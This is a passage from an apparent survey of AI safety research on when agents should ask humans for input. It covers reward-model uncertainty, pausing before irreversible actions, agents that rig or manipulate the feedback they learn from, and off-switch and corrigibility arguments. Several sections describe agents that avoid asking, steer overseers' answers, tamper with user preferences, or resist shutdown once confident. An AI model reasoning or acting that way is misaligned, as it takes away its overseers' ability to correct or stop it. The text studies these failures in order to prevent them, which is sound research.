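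Suppose the agent considers three possibilities: Alice prefers toast, she prefers cake, or she dislikes both. What she says has a probability of 0.99 if she prefers toast, 0.0001 if she prefers cake and 0.01 if she dislikes both. What she eats has probabilities of 0.0001, 0.99 and 0.01, in the same order. If the agent initially considers the three equally likely, its most probable conclusion, at 34%, is that Alice dislikes both, even though neither what she said nor what she ate supported that.

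Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent fall back on a wider range of reward functions, including compromises between the two sources. In another of their examples, an assistant has to book one of four flights: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, but her past choices suggest the reverse. An agent that trusts only her statement books the one-hour flight and sees no reason to ask. An agent that considers both views equally likely would book the five-hour flight if it could not ask, with an expected score of −35. If it learned which view was right, it could book a flight that scores −18, so a perfect answer is worth 17 points.

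With a wider range of reward functions, the agent loses some useful certainty. If both sources agree that it should use soap when washing dishes, it should not need to ask. But if both are wrong about something, an agent that assumes they are right wherever they agree will not correct the error.

### What tests of language reward models have found

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it gives a 70% chance that the overseer will prefer a response, the overseer should prefer it about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without identifying which of its predictions result from missing information.

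In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the combined predictions were well calibrated. They then let the agent choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Neither choosing the comparisons on which the ensemble members disagreed most nor choosing those with predictions closest to 50% worked better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the second rule favours comparisons on which people disagree, since noise varied a lot between comparisons.

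To find out why disagreement was such a poor guide, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a model whose choice probabilities were known, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. Disagreement was only weakly related to error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three ensemble members and at most 0.36 for 42. All the members started from the same pretrained language model, and Gleave and Irving think this made them too similar. Earlier ensembles of models trained from scratch had shown more promise, although Christiano's group had mixed results with one. Clarke reports that the group blamed its crude way of choosing questions.

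Gleave and Irving studied a single task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* covers newer models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets and tested on a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. The last-layer method performed best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods worked much better on a language model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose one, presumably because its features captured more of what people care about.

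*RewardUQ* also counts confident mistakes, in which the model ranks the wrong response higher and its confidence intervals for the two responses do not overlap. An agent would see little reason to ask in these cases. As model size grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes declined, and *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from size to overconfidence.

Average calibration was reasonable, with an error below 0.10 for most methods. The usual measure groups predictions by their stated probability, compares each group's average with the observed rate, and averages the gaps. This measure can miss serious errors about rare harms. If a model predicts a 0.1% chance of harm where the true rate is 1%, the gap is only 0.009, but the calculation undervalues a perfect answer by a factor of ten. Checking such a probability also takes a large test set, since 10,000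 cases with a true rate of 0.1% contain only about ten harmful ones.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. They adjust the width of the ranges until 90% of the scores in a held-out dataset fall inside. To test an uncertainty estimate, they measure the average squared error of the predicted scores on the half of the test cases where the estimated uncertainty is lowest.

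| Method | Helpfulness | Overall quality | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Adjusted ranges | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All the uncertainty estimates helped, and the new method had the lowest error on each dataset. The methods also differ in how well they predict scores, so the table does not isolate the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

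These ranges have two drawbacks for an agent deciding whether to ask. A wide range may mean that people disagree about a response, and further questions would not change that. A range that contains 90% of scores can also leave out a 1% chance of disaster. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that applies to individual responses, but it assumes that the possible scores cluster around a single peak, and a response that is usually good but occasionally terrible has two peaks.

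The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning tends to violate this by pushing the agent towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Pan and colleagues warn that severe changes of this kind may make their ranges unreliable, and *RewardUQ* deliberately left reinforcement learning out of its tests. Gleave and Irving trained their models on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, but the models were about as accurate on both, so the change was probably mild. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) provides some encouraging evidence from image recognition, where an epinet made much better joint predictions than an ensemble. That result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because an agent, unlike an image classifier, influences which cases it meets and moves towards those its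 reward model overrates.

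## Asking before actions that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent is clearing disk space. Deleting an old archive earns 1 and keeping it earns 0. The agent estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the archive is the only copy of something important, in which case deleting it loses 20. A perfect answer is worth only 0.00002, as in the earlier example, so if asking reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent deletes the archive without asking.

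On these numbers, the agent is right not to ask. Over a million such archives, asking each time would reduce total reward by 10,000 and prevent an expected loss of about 20. Without asking, the agent would have a 63% chance of destroying at least one irreplaceable archive, and it accepts this risk because its designers set the loss at 20. If the loss is really 20 million, deleting the archive without asking has a true expected reward of about −19, while asking first would have earned 0.99. The agent would have asked only if it had put the loss above 10,000. How well maximising expected reward protects against disaster therefore depends on the agent's figures for the chance and size of the loss.

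Experience can't correct those figures if the first mistake is final. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone periodically resets it. The methods below get the missing information from a person, and most decide when to ask based on the worst that could happen or how unfamiliar the situation is.

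### Forbidding whatever nobody has approved

The simplest precaution is to rule out every side effect the user has not permitted. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The shortest route dirties a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the quicker ones also involve moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot doesn't know which of these changes the user would mind, so it treats them all as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

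The robot may then ask one question about a limited number of features. It leaves out any feature that its best route would never change, whatever the user permitted, and chooses among the rest by minimax regret. For each possible question, it calculates the most reward it could miss by not asking a different one, and it asks the question for which this amount is smallest. Suppose the routes have the following values, and staying put is worth 0.

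| Route | Changes it needs permission for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Through the door, moving box 1 | Door, box 1 | 8 |
| Through the door, moving box 2 | Door, box 2 | 7 |
| Through the door, around the boxes | Door | 5 |

If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door. At worst, the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed both the door and box 1, and the robot gets 5 instead of 8. Asking about the door and box 1 could leave it 10 short, because the user might allow only the carpet.

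The robot doesn't need probabilities to choose a question this way, which is useful when no reliable ones are available. When they are available, ignoring them can waste a question. Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature, and there is a 1% chance that the user allows the carpet and a 90% chance that the user allows the door. Minimax regret still selects the carpet, although asking about it is worth only 0.1 on average, compared with 4.5 for the door.

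The choice of question affects only how much the robot achieves. The robot stays safe by leaving unapproved features alone, which requires a complete model of what each action changes and a user who knows which changes are acceptable. It can still cause a harm that is missing from its list of features. If the robot can ask repeatedly, it eventually runs out of questions, because the list is finite and each answer settles an item, but it may be able to stop sooner. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent asks about its reward until its worst-case regret is acceptably low. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh aim to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

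### Assuming the worst about the world

An agent without a complete model of its surroundings can still be cautious about which model is right. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that starts with a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. At every step, the agent

1. ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%;
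2. finds the policy that earns the most under whichever of these models is least favourable to it, and calls the result the pessimistic value;
3. draws one world-model and one model of a human mentor's behaviour from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world;
4. lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

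Otherwise, the agent chooses its own action. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They don't give a limit on the number of questions or how long this takes.

Under their main safety theorem, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes identical predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish the two, so the second model never loses probability relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore chooses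 another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a pessimistic value of zero.

The mentor only has to avoid causing the event. Nobody has to describe it to the agent in advance or be able to recognise it. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is easier for a person than vetting the agent's plans, because someone who would never accidentally cause a disaster may still fail to see that an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to one.

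The required pessimism can be extreme. The theorem limits the chance of failure to (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and the twin's initial probability is a thousand times smaller, a 1% limit on the chance of failure requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor take all the actions for a period would raise w and allow a lower β.

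The theorem fails if the agent's set of models leaves out the true model or the twin. It also stops applying to an event once the mentor has caused it, even by accident. Beneficial events have twins too, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid being the first to cure a disease. For any realistically rich set of models, the agent needs more computation than anyone has, and Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

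### Leaving doubtful actions to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an explicit limit on the number of questions, for a much simpler kind of problem. The agent must avoid traps, which are states from which it can never recover its long-run reward. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how a human advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state has at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-run action.

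These assumptions allow the agent to learn what is safe by watching the advisor, since any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If not, the agent delegates the action to the advisor.

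If the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long, Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations rises only about tenfold. The limit on total regret rises about 1,000-fold, so the limit on regret per step falls to about a tenth. A trap would deprive the agent of a fixed share of its later reward, so the agent can keep regret this low only if it rarely enters one. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who must be safe but needs to be right only occasionally.

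The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and this is the weak point. Otherwise, a remote possibility might force it to delegate indefinitely, but if it drops the true hypothesis, it may enter the trap. The limits also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having ten times as many hypotheses raises them more than thirtyfold. An advisor who takes even one fatal action breaks the guarantee, because the agent treats everything the advisor does as safe.

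### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent meets a limited number of states, but a robot or a medical assistant may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has to judge how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. The reward in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Repeating an action that is 99.99% safe for 10,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of survival, so a low average risk is not enough.

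The agent can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the possible situations form a line with 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and the agent has asked in only a few of them. It guesses in the rest and is wrong half the time. If the risk follows a pattern like the one in their proof, a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. After a million rounds, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million, although a perfectly safe policy exists.

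The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard algorithms can learn. The agent then uses such an algorithm to predict the mentor's choice, and finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the present one, the agent asks. Otherwise it usually acts on the prediction, but occasionally asks at random so that the algorithm keeps learning. The algorithm limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. As the run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

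The 2025 work extends this to agents whose actions determine which states they reach next, where some mistakes can never be reversed and nobody resets the agent. Its central theorem shows that as runs get longer, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds that of a mentor who starts from the same state, and questions become rare. An agent that got stuck in bad states would fall short of this, because the mentor's reward comes from the states the mentor would have reached. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the part due to worse actions and the part due to worse states. Dangerous disagreements with the mentor are rare and minor ones barely change which states the agent reaches, so its states remain nearly as good as the mentor's.

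The agent's questions can take a very long time to become rare. If a situation has n dimensions, the theorem's limit on the number of questions in T steps grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, this gives the following figures.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
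| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce them considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The mentor must be safe but need not be optimal or able to explain anything. The agent never sees a reward and learns only what the mentor would do, so the theorem doesn't promise that the agent will do better than the mentor. The greatest weakness is that the distance measure must detect unfamiliar situations perfectly. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray should usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size would treat two very different cases as alike.

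### Stopping at the last reversible step

These agents may ask about an action even when its effects are easy to reverse. An agent could ask less if it carried on with work that leaves its options open and paused only before closing one off. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose main subject was conflicting evidence about rewards, describe a rule for this. They measure the impact of an action a in state s as

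Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)],

where Q_r(s, a) is the reward the agent can still obtain after the action if r is the true reward function, and E_r averages over the reward functions it considers possible. Only losses count, so a reward function that the action makes easier to satisfy doesn't offset one that it makes harder. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a), where λ sets its caution.

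Earlier methods subtracted the impact from the reward itself, which discouraged any plan with a high-impact step. Here the agent subtracts it only when choosing its next action, so it can begin such a plan and stop partway. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated kitchen can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. If it doesn't know which the user wants, it should make the dough and then wait. Suppose there is enough dough for one dish, the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and waiting a step reduces later reward by 2%. With λ = 1, baking the cake scores about 0.01 and waiting about 0.49.

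The agent protects an option only if one of its reward functions values that option. In the kitchen, flour could become pasta but dough could not, so when pasta might have been the best dish, the agent kept the flour only if its list included a reward function that ranked pasta first. The agent also needs to know the environment well enough to calculate what it could still achieve after each action. The user needs to know the right reward only when the agent pauses, but the formula gives no estimate of how often the agent will pause or whether pauses become rarer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test the questions, so their agent stops at the dough without receiving an answer.

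### The archive under each rule

In the disk-clearing example, the agent can move the archive to a recycling folder before deleting it permanently. The rules lead to different decisions about the deletion.

| Rule | What the agent does | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Deletes the archive without asking | Saves questions when its estimates are right |
| Locked features with minimax regret | Keeps the archive until the user permits deletion | Needs no estimate of the chance or size of the loss |
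| Pessimism with a mentor | Keeps the archive or defers if β is above 0.999999, but may delete it at a lower β | Covers harms nobody has described |
| Delegation to an advisor | Lets the advisor decide, unless it has dropped the hypothesis that the advisor would never delete this archive | Has a known limit on the number of questions |
| Asking when unfamiliar | Asks, unless the mentor has already deleted a similar archive | Copes with situations that never repeat exactly |
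| Preserving option value | Moves the archive to the recycling folder and waits if λ is above about 1,000, but deletes it if λ = 1 | Does the reversible work without asking |

The rule of preserving option value fails at λ = 1 because impact is an average. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 gives an impact of 0.00002, too small to outweigh the 2% of reward the agent loses by waiting. The rule therefore depends on the same estimates as value of information, with λ as a safety margin. The four rules that use locked features, pessimism, delegation or unfamiliarity would lead to the same decision whether the loss was 20 or 20 million.

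That insensitivity wastes reward when the expected loss really is 20. If a million archives are unlike one another, an agent that asks about each one gives up 10,000 in reward to avoid an expected loss of 20, and an agent that keeps them all gives up about a million. Almost any action could conceivably lead to a disaster, so an agent that gives every possibility full weight may do nothing useful without its mentor.

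Designers can also make the value-of-information agent more cautious by having it treat the size of the loss as uncertain. If it allows a 0.1% chance that the loss is 20 million, the expected loss from destroying an irreplaceable archive is about 20,000. A perfect answer is then worth 0.02, so the agent asks. This works only if the designers think of the larger loss. If they can't be confident that they will, they could use value of information for reversible choices and a worst-case rule for the rest. The agent would then need to know which choices are reversible. This is clear for emptying a recycling folder but less clear for sending an email that someone may act on before the agent can correct it.

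## Agents that influence the answers or stop asking too soon

The proof that a free answer cannot lower expected reward assumed that the agent has no influence over the answer. An agent that learns its reward while pursuing it usually has some influence, because it chooses whom to ask, how to ask and what the overseer sees beforehand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show how such an agent can gain by choosing the answer it prefers.

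### Asking the parent who will say "banker"

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and whatever that parent says becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child expects a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother to get 10 instead of 1, and learns nothing because it could already predict both answers.

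The child would ask the mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because it would still expect 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both functions, by 10 to 9 under the banker reward function and by 1 to 0 under the doctor one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the child does worse by every reward function it might end up with.

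They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the environment determines which reward function is right and the agent's observations only tell it which environment it is in. If h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible environment, the probability of a reward function R must take the form

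P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments and P(R | μ) does not depend on the agent's actions. The child's learning process can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child knows about its parents.

| What the child knows | Average reward function after asking either parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Banker if it asks the mother, doctor if it asks the father | Riggable |
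| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |

In the middle row, the parents may disagree. The right career then depends on which parent the child happens to ask, and no fact about the world determines it.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and so the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. An agent that follows its best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty if its process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable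 process may therefore look harmless only because of the particular rewards the designers tried.

An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

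### Evidence about a fixed fact

An agent no longer benefits from steering the answer if the answer is only evidence about the reward. Suppose banking and medicine are equally likely to be the right career. Banking is worth 10 if it is right, medicine is worth 1 if it is right, and the wrong career is worth 0. A neutral question gets a true answer, and a leading question always gets "banker".

| Question | Expected reward if the answer is evidence | Expected reward if the answer defines the reward | True average reward |
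|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leading | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If an agent treats the answer as evidence, the leading question is worth nothing to it, because the answer would be "banker" in either case and Bayes' rule would leave the agent's probability at 50%. If the answer instead defines the agent's reward, the agent expects to double that reward by asking the leading question.

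The evidence-based agent is safe only if it correctly models how answers arise. Suppose its designers have it always assume that an answer is right 90% of the time, while it separately learns to predict what the overseer will say. It can then predict that the leading question will get the answer "banker", which will raise its probability for banking to 90% and make banking look worth 9. It therefore values the question at 4, although the true gain is zero. This fault seems easy to introduce by accident, since designers often set the model of the overseer by hand, as Myers and colleagues did.

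The fact the agent asks about also has to stay fixed. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and that might learn to change the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Even an agent with perfect beliefs would gain from this if it aimed to satisfy whatever preferences the user ends up with. Other kinds of influence only make a fixed goal easier to see. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people towards situations where their actions reveal more about their goals. This improves the robots' evidence, though people in a competitive setting may not want to reveal their goals.

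Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what the answer would have been under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing so.

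In the test, the agent moves on a small grid, with the father one step away and the mother two steps away in the other direction. Money is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy the agent goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
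|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent's learning process gives each career a weight of one half until the agent asks. The agent could predict that the answer would be "doctor", but hearing that answer would lower the reward it could expect, so it avoids asking.

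The remedy requires designers to define "asking" and "mother" in terms the agent can apply, and to choose a default policy that would produce good answers. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to correct the process later must give the agent some other reason not to interfere.

### Why an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

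An agent that never manipulates an answer may still stop asking because it no longer expects an answer to change its choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines an agent that tries to maximise a person's reward but is unsure what that reward is. The agent is considering one action, worth U to the person, and has three options.

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for an expected reward of E[U].
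- It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the person either allows it or switches the agent off.

A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the better of the other two options. The difference is the EVPI, and it is greater than zero if the agent thinks U might be positive and might be negative. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of harm, acting at once is worth 0.79 and waiting is worth 0.99.

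The game has no query cost. If waiting causes even a slight delay and harm is unlikely enough, the delay outweighs the gain from waiting, and the agent acts at once. The result also depends on how well the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of U has no reason to wait for someone who might choose wrongly. For example, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that an agent will defer to a person of limited rationality only if it is uncertain. It warns against machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty, which would include a reward model that produces a single score.

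In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) distinguishes learning an overseer's answer, which the agent can then ignore, from deferring, which commits the agent to obey it. In the earlier example, a free answer from an overseer who is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to an agent that knows this, while a commitment to obey it loses 0.038. In Neth's own example, a robot called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5 if her reply is always right. If her reply is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If ε is 2%, Rob may still listen to Alice's reply, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

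Rob's choice may be reasonable if its beliefs about Alice are reasonable. The approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying her preferences correctly, but now they have to specify Rob's prior correctly instead. Neth adds that some agents would not want even free information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

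*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. That assumption fails in the plagiarism case, where only the agent knows the source.

### When the prior is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if the designers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one game, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and can advise the agent. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent believes the −50 outcome is worth 54.

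The faulty agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no advice can change its choice, and it therefore values even a perfect answer at zero. In 5% of games the agent is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person advises. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. If the designers set the probability of harm to zero, the agent will dismiss the person's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

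Hard-coding the agent to shut down on command raises the average to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and switches the agent off if it disobeys. But if a route to its goal avoids the switch, the agent will take it. Carey considers two ways to discourage this.

- The designers can give the agent a large reward for shutting down. It then also shuts down when it is working properly.
- They can compensate it for shutting down with the reward it would otherwise have expected. Its behaviour then depends on trifles. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it carries a small penalty, and avoids it if there is a small reward for doing so.

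A trial period can fail too. Milli and colleagues proposed an agent that obeys a person for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicted the person's choices. If the predictions were poor, it keeps obeying. Carey imagines an agent that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". The person always takes the good action, so the agent predicts "a" every time and passes the check. It then takes the bad action for the rest of the run.

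### The argument from full updating

Even a well-designed agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this removes the agent's reason to defer, possibly long before it has finished learning.

Suppose an agent thinks people have one of three aims, all equally likely. Achieving the right aim is worth 100 and achieving a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the agent off, they will pursue the right aim themselves and get a value of 60.

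| Option | Reward the agent expects |
|---|---|
| Pursue its best guess now | 33 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, learn the aim at a cost of 5, then pursue it | 95 |

The last option makes the agent resist being switched off, which it would otherwise accept, even though it is still as uncertain as before. If people actually have a fourth aim that the agent's prior excludes, and none of the other three does them any good, they get 0 instead of 60.

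Making people's behaviour uninformative might keep the agent uncertain, but the agent would then learn nothing from their use of the off switch and would have no reason to respect it. The article adds that an agent averages over any uncertainty it cannot resolve, and so behaves as if it had a single fixed reward function.

The natural reply is that a fully informed agent does not need to defer. If one of the three aims is right and the agent interprets people's behaviour correctly, people do get 95 by leaving it on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that an agent which already knows what the person will say is indifferent between proposing a plan and carrying it out. If proposing reduces the reward at all, the agent prefers to carry out the plan without proposing it.

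Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argues that an agent could become certain of a terrible aim only if its prior gave every better aim zero probability, which should never happen. Until it is certain, he says, it will act cautiously and ask permission, even to continue observing, unless it knows that observing is harmless. He adds that an agent whose final reward function was off by 0.1% would probably still do far more for people than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky replies that the agent stops asking when the drawbacks of getting more information outweigh its value, whether or not the agent is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would end far from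 their real values, and that the resulting agent would not let them correct the rule.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. They seem to agree on what would follow in either case. But people want an off switch mainly for the case in which the model is wrong, and in that case the agent's own calculation gives it no reason to accept one. Russell's 0.1% figure does not show how bad such an error would be. The bound by Cohn and colleagues limits the loss when two reward functions are close in every state. A reward function that is right in 99.9% of states and badly wrong in the rest does not meet that condition, and an agent seeking high reward may move towards the states where its reward function is too high.

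### Broader priors and compulsory questions

Designers can give the agent a broader prior, one that assigns zero probability to fewer possibilities. This would correct Carey's faulty agent if its prior included the chance of a reversed sign. But Carey considers reasoning over every possible world and value function intractable, and designers can include only the kinds of error they have thought of. A broad prior can also leave the agent too uncertain about reward, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes can make a system underperform. In the act-or-abstain example, an agent that puts the chance of harm at 5% instead of the true 1% will ask a perfect overseer at any query cost below 0.95. At a cost of 0.5, it earns 0.49 on average, whereas acting without asking would earn 0.79.

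A minimum rate of questions doesn't depend on the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent must ask about a random 1% of its actions before taking them. If each question reduces its reward by 0.05, the rule reduces its reward by an average of only 0.0005 per action. If the agent has a harmful habit it doesn't recognise, it will cause harm 99 times on average before it asks about a harmful action. That average is the same whether one action in ten is harmful or one in a million, though the rarer harm takes much longer to find. The rule is therefore useful for minor harms that recur, but it gives little protection against a harm that is unacceptable even once.

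The answers also have to change the agent's behaviour. Carey's faulty agent would ask as required and then carry on as before. Compulsory questions can still be worth asking when the agent would learn nothing from them, because designers can compare the answers with the agent's predictions and retrain it if the two disagree. The questions would have to continue throughout deployment, since the agent may meet situations that never arose in a trial period.

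### Answers that the agent's actions cannot favour

Uesato and colleagues separate the action the agent takes from the one the overseer judges. At every step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. The answer makes only the action it asked about more or less likely. The overseer's score, called approval, covers the action's long-term consequences.

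Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next score. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With separate draws, an agent that tampers 20% of the time averages 3 when it asks about work and 2 when it asks about tampering. The bonus raises both averages equally, so work averages 1 point more than tampering however often the agent tampers.

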